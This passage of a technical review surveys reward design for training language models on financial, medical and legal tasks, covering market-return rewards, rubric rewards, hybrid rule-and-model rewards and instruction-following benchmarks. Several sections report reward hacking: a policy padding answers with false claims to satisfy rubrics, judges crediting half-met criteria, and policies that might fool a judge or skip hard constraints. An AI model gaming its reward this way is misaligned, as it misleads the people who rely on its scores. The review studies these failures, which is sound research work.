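| Return only | 37.6 ± 1.8% | 3.03 | 0.437 | 12.6 ± 1.2% | 1.71 | 0.659 |
| Fixed-effect reward | 39.4 ± 1.2% | 3.07 | 0.956 | 11.4 ± 2.8% | 1.47 | 0.758 |
| Dynamic-effect reward | 37.8 ± 1.7% | 3.04 | 0.974 | 15.3 ± 4.3% | 1.95 | 0.777 |

In China, the check on reasoning restored the reasoning score as intended, without lowering returns. It did not clearly raise them either, since the dynamic-effect reward and the return alone are only 0.2 points apart. In the US, the untrained model earned more than any trained version, and DeepSeek-R1, which had no training for this task, earned 21.3 per cent. Sun and colleagues say the dynamic-effect reward generalises better between markets, which is true only in comparison with the other two rewards. The fixed-effect policy had much better reasoning scores than the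 return-only one but earned slightly less in the US, so ungrounded reasoning does not fully explain why the training transferred badly.

The method of checking mattered more than the formula. When the judge read the whole prompt instead of the retrieved passages, the trained policy earned 26.5 per cent on A-shares, less than the untrained model.

The standard deviations measure variation between the five training runs. All five were tested on the same four months of prices, so the standard deviations don't show how much results would vary under other market conditions. No Sharpe ratio in the table reaches the 3.4 that a four-month test requires, and in both markets the index had a higher ratio than every trained policy. Chinese shares were rising quickly, which favours policies that pick riskier shares. The largest fall from a peak was 12.0 per cent with the dynamic-effect reward, compared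 with 9.8 per cent before training and 4.2 per cent for the index.

### FinSMART: prices as labels for sentiment

*FinSMART* (Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic, July 2026), from Imperial College London, gives the policy a narrower task. The policy reads a news article about a company and classifies the sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Earlier models learned this from fixed sets of financial texts that people had labelled, whereas FinSMART takes its labels from the share price on the day of publication.

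The label is "up" if the share rises and beats the S&P 500 index by more than 0.5 percentage points, and "down" if it falls and trails the index by more than 0.5 percentage points. Any other result is labelled "neutral", such as a 1 per cent fall on a day when the index falls 3 per cent. The reward depends on the label and the policy's answer.

| Market label | Policy answers positive | Policy answers neutral | Policy answers negative |
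|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Neutral | −1 | +0.1 | −1 |
| Down | −1.5 | −1 | +2 |

The large reward for a correct direction stops the policy from answering "neutral" to everything, but it also favours guessing a direction quite strongly. If the policy assigns equal probability to up and down, guessing either one earns more on average than answering "neutral", unless the chance of a neutral label is above 53 per cent.

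Using same-day prices removes most of the noise. For articles from The Motley Fool, the correlation between the original model's sentiment and the share's return relative to the index was 0.41 on the day of publication and 0.03 on the next day. Detecting a correlation of 0.41 takes about 23 independent observations, compared with more than 4,000 for 0.03. One likely reason is that many articles describe a price move that has already happened. For those articles, the reward is close to an ordinary reference answer, because the direction of the move is in the text. This reward teaches the policy to read news but doesn't test whether its reading predicts later prices.

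The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO on about 30,000 articles published before 2019. They then ranked companies each day by the sentiment of their news from January 2019 to June 2021. A simulated portfolio bought the top 35 per cent at the next morning's opening price, bet against the bottom 35 per cent, and closed both positions a day later.

| Model | Cumulative return | Sharpe ratio | Rank correlation with next-day returns |
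|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | 69.3% | 1.09 | – |
| FinDPO, trained on human labels | 109.8% | 1.12 | 0.053 |
| FinSMART | 264.9% | 1.97 | 0.061 |
| FinSMART, retrained every six months | 406.2% | 2.41 | 0.065 |

FinSMART earned 141 per cent more than FinDPO, which uses the same base model (the paper's abstract gives 220 per cent). The rank correlation, which measures the quality of the signal more directly, was only 15 per cent higher. Retraining added further gains. These were larger in periods with more new articles, so the amount of data may have mattered as well as its freshness.

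### Long tests and clean tests

FinSMART's test is long enough for a Sharpe ratio of 1.97 to be statistically significant, and it includes the crash of early 2020. But Llama 3 dates from 2024, so its original training data probably contained accounts of what happened to these companies in 2019–2021. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) warns of this overlap. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing values to within 1 per cent for dates inside its training period but made much larger errors for later dates. It also cites a finding that most published trading agents stop beating simple baselines when tested on dates after the training period. FinDPO could use the same memorised information, so this alone does not explain FinSMART's lead, unless training on prices taught the policy to use it more.

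Trade-R1 has the opposite problem. Its researchers chose a test period after the model's knowledge ends, which left only four months. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which testing only on later data removes the leak but leaves too short a period for much statistical power. A short period can also mislead about whether returns are positive or negative. Chen and Wang measured an overall gain of 0.062 per cent a day, but their results showed a daily loss of 0.10 per cent in the first half of 2024 and a daily gain of 0.21 per cent in the second.

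Researchers can build a test that is both long and free of leakage by training a series of models, each on text up to a different year, and giving each one only the following year's news. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this and reports that models with knowledge of later events appear to predict returns better than they could have at the time. Nobody has yet repeated the FinSMART comparison on such models.

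Trading costs could remove much of FinSMART's return. Its cumulative return is the sum of daily returns over about 630 days, which average roughly 0.42 per cent before costs. At Chen and Wang's rate of 0.10 per cent per trade, replacing the whole portfolio each day would cost 0.40 per cent a day, because both halves have to be opened and closed. The cost would be lower if some companies stayed in the portfolio, and large US shares can be cheaper to trade. At 0.05 per cent per trade, replacing the whole portfolio daily would leave about half the return. Trade-R1 does include trading costs in its reward.

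### Ranks, labels and the return of the judge

Other researchers have adjusted the return to make it less noisy. *Trading-R1* (2025), an earlier, separate project with a similar name, divides returns over 3, 7 and 15 days by recent volatility and sorts the result into five labels from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Its reward also depends on how coherent the written argument is and whether evidence supports its claims. *FinRankGRPO* (2026) rewards the policy for ranking assets in order of their later returns, and *AlphaPilot* (2026) rewards trading signals that correlate with returns across many shares in a later period. Ranking limits the effect of any one extreme return, and comparing many assets averages out some of the luck.

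Trade-R1 uses a judge to check the reasoning, which brings back the weaknesses of judges. Under the dynamic-effect reward, reasoning that satisfies the judge can triple the reward for a gain and halve the penalty for a loss. The evaluation uses the same kind of score, so the result of 0.974 is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step and leave open whether the model would learn to fool the judge in a longer run.

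The retrieval step selects passages that resemble the policy's output, so it may favour evidence that supports the choice over evidence against it. It also does not account for shares that the policy should have chosen but did not. In addition, none of the three scores measures whether the policy followed its instructions. In one sample from the paper, the prompt asked for distressed companies with new management. The output stated several times that the news mentioned no such companies, then recommended five that had reported good results or forecasts. Each recommendation had some support in the news.

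*Janus-Q* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels instead of a judge. Finance professionals assigned each of 62,400 Chinese news articles to one of ten types of event. If the policy predicts the wrong direction for the share price, it gets no credit for anything else. If it gets the direction right but the event type wrong, the reward for profit shrinks. A program can check both, so flattering prose has no effect on the result. Adding this reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the predicted direction from 54.6 to 58.7 per cent and the Sharpe ratio from 1.13 to 1.31. However, the test lasted less than three months, and over such a short period the ratio would have to be about 4 to be statistically significant. The event label is also a weak check on reasoning, since a policy can recognise a merger and still misjudge what it is worth.

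## Expert judgement written down as criteria

In Trade-R1, a judge scored every recommendation on the same three general qualities. A rubric can be more specific, with criteria for one type of task or even one question. Experts, or a model working from an expert's answer, set the criteria and their weights before training. A judge then decides whether each rollout meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the verdicts. A rubric is therefore a middle ground between a rule check and an ordinary judge, because a language model grades the answers against standards that come from experts.

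Suppose an investment firm is considering a company that gets 40 per cent of its revenue from one customer. Its partners set three criteria for the memo:

- The valuation uses the right figures from the accounts and calculates correctly (weight 5).
- The memo names the loss of the largest customer as the main risk (weight 3).
- The memo states the highest price the firm should pay (weight 2).

If c is 1 for a criterion that the memo meets and 0 for one that it misses, and w is the criterion's weight, the reward is

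r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

| Memo | Valuation (5) | Main risk (3) | Highest price (2) | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 1.59 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 | 0.12 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | −0.86 |
| D | Yes | No | No | 0.5 | −0.86 |

If the reward required all three criteria, memos B, C and D would all get 0, and a group without memo A would give the policy no training signal. The weighted sum still ranks B above C and D. But one wrong verdict can reverse the direction of training. If the judge accepts C's faulty valuation, C's reward rises to 1.0 and the group mean to 0.8, so B's reward falls below the mean and training makes B less likely.

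Memos C and D get the same reward although only C has the valuation wrong. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from exam scoring, which estimates an answer's quality from the pattern of verdicts and gives more weight to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. A small Qwen model trained with this method scored an average of 1.7 points higher across four test sets than with ordinary GRPO. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which may not hold for a memo with perfect arithmetic and poor judgement.

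### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, tested the approach on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Each criterion was essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 16 answers to each question for GPT-4o-mini to judge.

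One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, one for the formula and one for the safe dose. A response that applies the formula to the patient's figures but gives 780 units as the dose would earn about a third of the possible reward. In Intuit's financial-advice experiment, by contrast, any recommendation that failed the criterion on serious harm scored 0.

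The researchers compared two ways of using a rubric. In the first, the judge checks each criterion and the formula adds up the results. In the second, which worked better, the judge reads all the criteria and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. In the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric reward improved on a 1-to-10 score from a judge without a rubric by up to 31 per cent, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physicians' grading criteria. The relative gain was up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that can be marked without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

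A smaller experiment compared the sources of the criteria. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's plain score | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
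| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Experts' knowledge helped, but an expert could supply it as a reference answer instead of a list of criteria. In the table, even the weakest version of the rubrics beats a judge with a reference answer, but only by 0.3 points, which Gunjal and colleagues describe as a clear lead. In further tests, removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent.

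### What physicians' criteria cost

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) reported a much larger effort to involve physicians. For each of 7,034 real medical questions, three physicians chose the better of two models' answers, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric to explain the majority's choice. One physician then corrected the draft and another audited it, and they repeated this until they agreed. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

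The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2 per rubric. That is about four months of full-time work for one person, whereas an expert would need 44 years to grade every answer in a run the size of DeepSeek's. But all three physicians preferred the same answer in only 55.2 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent if they had chosen at random. In the other cases, the rubric reflects the majority view, and one of the three physicians disagreed with it.

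Training on these rubrics raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 5.2 to 22.9 per cent on the hardest part of HealthBench, slightly above GPT-5.1-Instant (20.8 per cent). To cover more questions without more physicians, the researchers condensed the rubrics into 119 principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, type of task and the user's expertise. One principle is to avoid a definite diagnosis in serious cases that need an in-person examination. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 33.4 per cent. Lyu and colleagues describe their training as offline, meaning that it does not rely on a judge to grade new rollouts as the policy changes, so their policy had less opportunity to exploit a judge than one trained with GRPO.

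*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reuses general health criteria across questions and datasets, so that each one doesn't need a new rubric. Generic criteria failed in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which suggests that this reuse has limits, although a criterion like "the response is concise" is far vaguer than a principle for emergencies.

### What a rubric leaves out

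HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so a model trained to satisfy criteria may do well on it without giving better answers. In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested for this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by grading the same answers with and without the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts with model-written rubrics and a fairly reliable judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared its answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent.

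| Quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help to explain the decline. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. Listing the facts that a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or long-winded. The policy learned to include more, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since the researchers did not train with a more balanced rubric. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench have a similar imbalance, with 76.1 per cent of the weight on content that should be present. Such an imbalance may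 be why removing the pitfall criteria had no visible effect in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

In October, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested a remedy on the same medical data. They observed that a rubric score measures only recall, the share of the desired content that the answer covers. Their reward, FORK, also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. It combines the two, P for precision and R for recall, in

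(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where a β above 1 gives more weight to recall. With β = 1, this is the formula behind the exact reward for explaining access decisions.

For example, one investment memo might meet all three criteria in 20 sentences, of which 8 are necessary and correct. Another might leave out the highest price but have 8 sentences that are all necessary and correct. An ordinary rubric scores them 1.0 and 0.8. Their precision is 0.4 and 1, so FORK with β = 1 scores them 0.57 and 0.89 and ranks the shorter memo higher.

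A language model decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among the sentences that address it, so ten sentences about the largest customer would get a tenth of a point each. A sentence counts as unnecessary if it scores below a threshold that the model sets.

GPT-5.4 preferred the answers of the model trained with the ordinary reward to the original model's in only 10.6 per cent of comparisons on the medical test set and 22.1 per cent on HealthBench. With FORK, the figures were 68.0 and 74.1 per cent. Coverage of the criteria stayed about the same, but the answers were 2.6 times shorter. A model still makes all the judgements, and Ryu and colleagues found that the candidate graders agreed only moderately with stronger models on which sentences were necessary.

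### Criteria that reward the wrong thing

Judges also misapply criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion that all three stronger judges rejected. In about a third of them, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. For example, a memo might pass for naming the largest customer even though it doesn't call the loss of that customer a risk. With the weaker of the two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly earned credit that was undeserved rose from 39 to 65 per cent during medical training. With the stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

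Splitting a two-part criterion makes it easier to judge, but *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that very small criteria give partial credit to confidently wrong answers. It recommends using the smallest criteria that are still meaningful. If the firm split its valuation criterion into "states the earnings", "states a multiple" and "multiplies them", a memo that used another company's earnings could earn most of the points. The paper also warns against criteria tied to particular wording. Its rubric writers read answers from several models and restate what the user wants before writing any criteria.

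In a legal answer, a fine point about a precedent is worth little if the conclusion is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) therefore gives each criterion in a legal rubric one of four roles. Foundation criteria cover the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes, and bonus criteria cover optional detail. Penalties subtract points for errors, and activation criteria determine whether another criterion applies. A formula can then withhold bonus points from an answer that fails the foundation criteria.

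*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, also uses criteria written by experts. Legal practitioners and researchers first agreed on standards in eight areas, such as urgent procedural advice and differences between jurisdictions, and then wrote criteria for each question. These criteria are used to evaluate models, but their effect as a training reward has not yet been shown. The strongest evidence on training with lawyers' criteria still comes from *LexReward*, which turned them into a preference model, but this evidence is much more limited than the evidence from medicine.

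### The Vanguard study

A hundred expert grades are too few to train a preference model, but they may be enough to write a rubric. In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries from 0 to 2, according to whether the documents that each query retrieved answered the user's question. The experts also explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria:

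| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 |
| Keeps the important names, dates and terms | 0.25 |
| Adds terms that make the search more specific | 0.25 |
| Is a clean, single-line query | 0.15 |

A judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points, and the rubric score is the weighted average divided by 2. A query with 2, 1, 1 and 2 points scores 0.75.

A program calculates a second score from the search results. A document that contains the known answer adds 1/log₂(n + 1) if it appears at rank n. The program divides the total by 2.13, the value when all of the top three contain the answer, and limits the result to 1. It then reduces the score if the query has lost too many of the question's words or is badly formed. The reward is

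a × retrieval score + (1 − a) × rubric score

With a = 0.85, a well-formed query that finds the answer only in the second document has a retrieval score of 0.30. If its rubric score is 0.75, its reward is 0.36. Queries that find nothing can still get different rewards if their rubric scores differ.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 79,000 questions and tested it on 9,000.

| Method | Answer in top 3 | Answer in top 10 | Groups with a learning signal |
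|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% | 83.3% | – |
| Rewriting by prompt, no training | 67.9% | 80.6% | – |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 68.0% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| Retrieval score only | 71.9% | 82.0% | 41.4% |
| Retrieval score and rubric (a = 0.85) | 74.0% | 83.9% | 44.6% |

The rubric scored 6 points higher in the top three than the pass-or-fail reward, but only about 2 points higher than no rewriting, since the pass-or-fail reward made the model worse than no rewriting. The retrieval score alone did no better than no rewriting, possibly because a query can avoid the penalty for lost words by copying the question, whereas the rubric also gives points for adding useful terms.

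The three blend weights that the researchers tried gave similar results, between 73.6 and 74.0 per cent. Two other language models, which were not used in training and did not see the rubric, also gave slightly higher marks to the final answers. The rubric made the policy less dependent on the number of documents used in training. When the researchers trained with the top ten documents and tested with the top three, the policy without the rubric lost 3.0 points, while those with it lost at most 0.4.

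The questions were not about finance, and the four criteria were also general. The researchers would replace these criteria for a specialist field. The retrieval score also needs a known answer to each question, so a financial firm would have to collect answers for its own documents. The comparison with the pass-or-fail reward is less reliable because the software replaced uniform groups with new ones only for the richer rewards, and because nobody trained a model on the rubric score alone.

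### A rule check that sets the range

Adding two scores together, as Vanguard did, lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. In Fin-PRM's mixed reward, a wrong answer could beat a right one for this reason. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, a study led from Meta and presented at ICLR, designed a reward called HERO that prevents it. A rule check first divides the rollouts into right and wrong. A learned reward model then ranks the rollouts within each set. If x is a rollout's position between the lowest score in its set (0) and the highest (1), the reward is

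−α + 2αx for a wrong answer

1 − β + 2βx for a right answer

With α and β set to 0.05, wrong answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and right answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. If the reward model scores two right answers 3 and 5 and two wrong answers 4 and 6, their rewards are 0.95, 1.05, −0.05 and 0.05, in that order. The wrong answer that scored 6 gets a lower reward than either right answer, even though its score was the highest.

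The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers could be checked by rule. They tested it on similar problems and on problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, using GPT-4o to grade the latter.

| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Rule check | 58.3% | 57.1% |
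| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

HERO's gains came partly from groups in which every answer was wrong, where a rule check alone gives no signal. On one of the hard-to-check tests, ranking only the wrong answers raised accuracy from 62.2 to 68.4 per cent, while ranking only the right ones raised it to 65.2. However, if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the narrow range does not limit the reward model's influence in groups with only wrong answers. Rewards of −0.05 and 0.05 then produce advantages as large as rewards of 0 and 1 would, and the policy learns entirely from the reward model in these groups.

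HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 69.4 to 73.2 per cent on the same test. But the weighting could help only in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that division cancels any factor applied to a whole group. The test has 250 problems, so chance could produce a difference of 3.8 points.

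The gain was smaller when the training problems were hard to check (56.5 per cent on the hard tests, compared with 54.2 for the rule check), because the checker seldom accepted an answer. Credit memos would have a different problem. If the check confirms the ratios and a rubric ranks the memos within each set, a reckless recommendation with perfect ratios always scores higher than a sound one with a small error in its ratios. The method works best when the rule check tests what matters most.

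Rubrics can be combined with other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used rule checks for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open ones, and got better results than with either alone. *LegalEvolver* (2026) trains a model to predict court judgments and adds a rubric score for its legal searches to the rewards for outcome and format. The rubric depends on the legal issue and on which of four search tools the model uses. A rollout without searches gets no rubric reward, which may encourage the model to search unnecessarily.

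### Bridgewater's investors as labellers

Experts can recognise a good answer without being able to state their criteria. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab therefore used investors' decisions as training data. In June 2026, Thinking Machines Lab published the work as *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, and Bridgewater published a second version on its own site.

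The study covers six tasks in sorting documents. In three, the model judges whether a document is relevant: a news article to a senior investor, a central bank's document to the direction of interest rates, and a research document to a particular question. In the others, it separates new analysis from repeated material in research, and finds where standard text begins in a document or an email. Articles about President Trump's claim to Greenland and his threat of tariffs on China both combine geopolitics and finance, but an investor would find only the second relevant to US markets.

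Leading models averaged about 50 per cent accuracy with a simple prompt. Instructions written by the investors raised this to the mid-70s, and automatic improvement of the prompts did not raise it further. The best of these models reached 78.2 per cent, just below the 80 per cent that the investors wanted.

For training data, the researchers first bought labels from non-experts, but many of the labels were wrong. They trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same examples and sent the investors only the examples where its answer differed from the label. This saves a lot of expert time, but it misses any mistake the model has learned to repeat.

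They then trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning. The posts do not define the basic reward, though a program could simply compare each answer with the stored label. From that reward, the final method subtracts a penalty for drifting from a teacher:

r = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

The two probabilities are the ones the current model and the teacher assign to the answer's tokens. The advantage is r minus the group mean, not divided by the standard deviation. The teacher is an earlier copy of the model. Every 20 steps, the software replaces it if accuracy on separate validation data has reached a new high.

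| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| After ordinary GRPO | 73.5% |
| After the final method | 84.7% |
| Best leading model with investors' instructions | 78.2% |

The trained model made about 30 per cent fewer errors than the best of the leading models and cost 13.8 times less to run. Most of the improvement over the original Qwen model came from ordinary GRPO. The final method also trained on one task at a time in rotation and clipped updates differently. Without the rotation, accuracy fell to 72.2 per cent, lower than with ordinary GRPO, so the effects of the separate changes are not additive. The posts give no margins of error.

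Thinking Machines Lab argues that a prompt can convey only what an expert can put into words. If so, a rubric would have the same limit. The experiment does not settle this, because it compares prompted models with a trained one, and nobody trained the Qwen model on the investors' written criteria.

Both organisations benefit from the conclusion that firms should train their own models. Thinking Machines Lab offers Tinker, the training service that the researchers used and the posts recommend. Bridgewater manages money for clients, says it is building an "artificial investor", and presents its investors' judgement as the source of the model's advantage. The results come from the two organisations' internal evaluation, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out.

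## Benchmarks and released datasets as sources of reward

Bridgewater had its own investors to label documents. A firm without such experts can look for a published benchmark, which already has questions and a way to mark the answers. But researchers build benchmarks to measure models, and in an evaluation a model usually answers each question once or a few times. During training, the model answers the same questions many times and the same checker scores it each time, so a fault that hardly affects a measurement can determine what the model learns.

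### What a benchmark needs before a policy can train on it

The developer needs the code that grades the answers, because a small difference in rounding or parsing changes which rollouts earn a reward. The code also has to settle doubtful cases without a person.

A training dataset needs enough prompts, and they have to differ in more than their wording. DeepSeek's run drew about 333,000 prompts in total. A run of that length on a benchmark of 88 prompts would use each one nearly 3,800 times. A policy can learn from repeated questions, but with so few of them the developer can't tell whether it has learned a general skill or a habit that happens to suit those 88. For the same reason, the developer must keep some of the material out of training and use it as a test.

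A dataset's licence has to allow training. The MIT licence lets anyone use the material commercially as long as copies keep the copyright and licence notice. A public repository with no licence does not give that permission.

Lastly, the score must still measure the intended ability when a policy is trained to maximise it. This condition is the hardest to check in advance, and a benchmark can meet the other four and still fail it.

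*Financial Instruction Following Evaluation (FIFE)* (Matlin, Siddharth and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow detailed instructions in financial writing. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) generates financial calculations from templates, and *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) sets problems in risk management. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) covers general writing instead of finance, but it also trains policies, using a set of constraints called IFTrain. Its test is called IFBench.

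| Resource | What checks the answer | Prompts | What is left for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFE | A Python function for each constraint | 88 | No separate set |
| FinChain | A Python template that computes every step | 290 templates, with unlimited numbers | New numbers in the same templates |
| RiskReason | A reference answer for every required field | 205 | No separate set |
| IFTrain and IFBench | A Python function for each constraint | 60,000–100,000 in most training runs, 300 in the test | 58 types of constraint that training never uses |

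FIFE and FinChain both carry the MIT licence. RiskReason has a public repository, whose terms a developer should check before training on it.

### FIFE

Matlin and colleagues published the FIFE benchmark in December 2025. The abstract of its earlier version, *Instruction Following for Finance* (IFF), lists research on verifiable rewards in finance as a purpose of the release. The 88 human-written prompts are designed to resemble an analyst's work, and each can chain several constraints.

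The code, in gtfintechlab's *FIFE* repository, has more than 40 finance constraints. Their names indicate what they ask for:

| Name in the code | What it appears to require |
|---|---|
| credit:table_spread_vs_carry | A table that compares bonds' credit spreads with the income from holding them |
| ir:six_bullets_verb_buyback | Six bullet points for investors, with verbs and a share buyback |
| risk:var_numbered_boldusd | A numbered list on value at risk (a measure of possible losses), with dollar amounts in bold |
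| deriv:black76_latex_sigma | The Black-76 formula for pricing options, typeset with its volatility symbol |
| compliance:rule10b5_numbered | Numbered points on Rule 10b-5, the US rule against securities fraud |

These constraints mostly concern the form of an answer. A program can confirm that a dollar amount is in bold without checking whether the amount is correct. A policy trained only on such checks could therefore learn to format a risk report without learning to calculate the risk.

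The code records which constraints each response met and whether it met them all, and a developer can use the first record to give partial credit. Suppose a prompt has five constraints and the policy has an independent 60 per cent chance of meeting each one. A rollout meets all five 7.8 per cent of the time, so with an all-or-nothing reward, all eight rollouts in a group would fail about 52 per cent of the time. If the reward is the share of constraints met, a rollout that meets four earns 0.8 and one that meets two earns 0.4, and all eight rewards are the same in fewer than one group in a thousand. But if every constraint counts equally, a policy can collect most of the reward while always skipping the hardest one. A developer can reduce this problem by giving that constraint more weight.

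FIFE has a strict mode, which checks the response as written, and a loose mode, which also checks cleaned-up versions, for instance with formatting marks removed, so that responses with minor flaws can pass. The loose mode helps a researcher distinguish models that failed to follow an instruction from models that only added a stray line. As a reward, though, it would not penalise the stray line, so strict checking is better for training.

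Matlin and colleagues tested 53 models without giving them worked examples.

| Best model of each kind | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Proprietary | 65.9 | 70.5 |
| Open-source | 45.5 | 48.9 |

The strict scores correspond to 67, 58 and 40 of the 88 prompts. The open-weight model therefore leads the proprietary one by nine prompts, which would be only about 1.5 standard errors if the two results were independent samples. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use now. The repository also lists sample scores, including 75.2 per cent for the small Llama-3.1-8B, but marks them as needing an update.

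Matlin and colleagues did not train a policy, so their paper offers no evidence that FIFE's reward improves financial writing. FIFE has only 88 prompts, so the more promising use is to attach its checkers to thousands of new requests and keep the original prompts as a test.

### Overfitting to a short list of constraints

Even with new requests, a policy might learn to satisfy only FIFE's 40 or so constraints. FIFE's code is adapted from Google's IFEval, a general test with 25 types of constraint across 541 prompts, according to *The Compliance Gap* (2026). What happened to IFEval is a reason to take this risk seriously.

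By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80 per cent on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote 58 constraints that IFEval lacks, such as using two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50 per cent on them. Some of the drop occurred because the researchers chose challenging constraints, but they attribute much of it to developers having trained models on IFEval's short list of constraints.

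To test whether variety would help, they wrote another 29 constraints for training, combined them with IFEval's 25 and attached the full set to ordinary requests. They trained with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt. The table shows the effect on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of its answers.

| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
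| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After its original training with verifiable rewards | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| After training on the varied constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Varied constraints plus a preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on varied constraints raised the policy's score on unseen constraint types by 19 points, so some of what it learned generalised. It still passed fewer than half of the IFBench prompts, compared with 92 per cent on IFEval, whose constraint types it had trained on.

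Further runs separated several kinds of variety:

- Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than stopping at three, even though the tests use no more than three.
- Many constraints contain a number, such as a maximum of 20 sentences. A policy trained on one range of numbers did worse on a different range. Training on a range wider than the test's worked as well as training on the test's own range, and often better.
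- Adding more of IFEval's constraints to the 29 new ones improved the IFEval score but made little difference on IFBench.
- Leaving out all constraints on length or on keywords did the most harm to the IFEval score, while leaving out those on capital letters or layout did almost none.

A checker can also select data for other training methods, but that worked less well. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same checkers to build pairs of passing and failing answers, then trained a model directly on the pairs. It scored 79.7 per cent on IFEval, compared with 89.7 per cent for GRPO on the same prompts. The scores were closer on IFBench, at 29.3 per cent for training on pairs and 30.6 per cent for GRPO.

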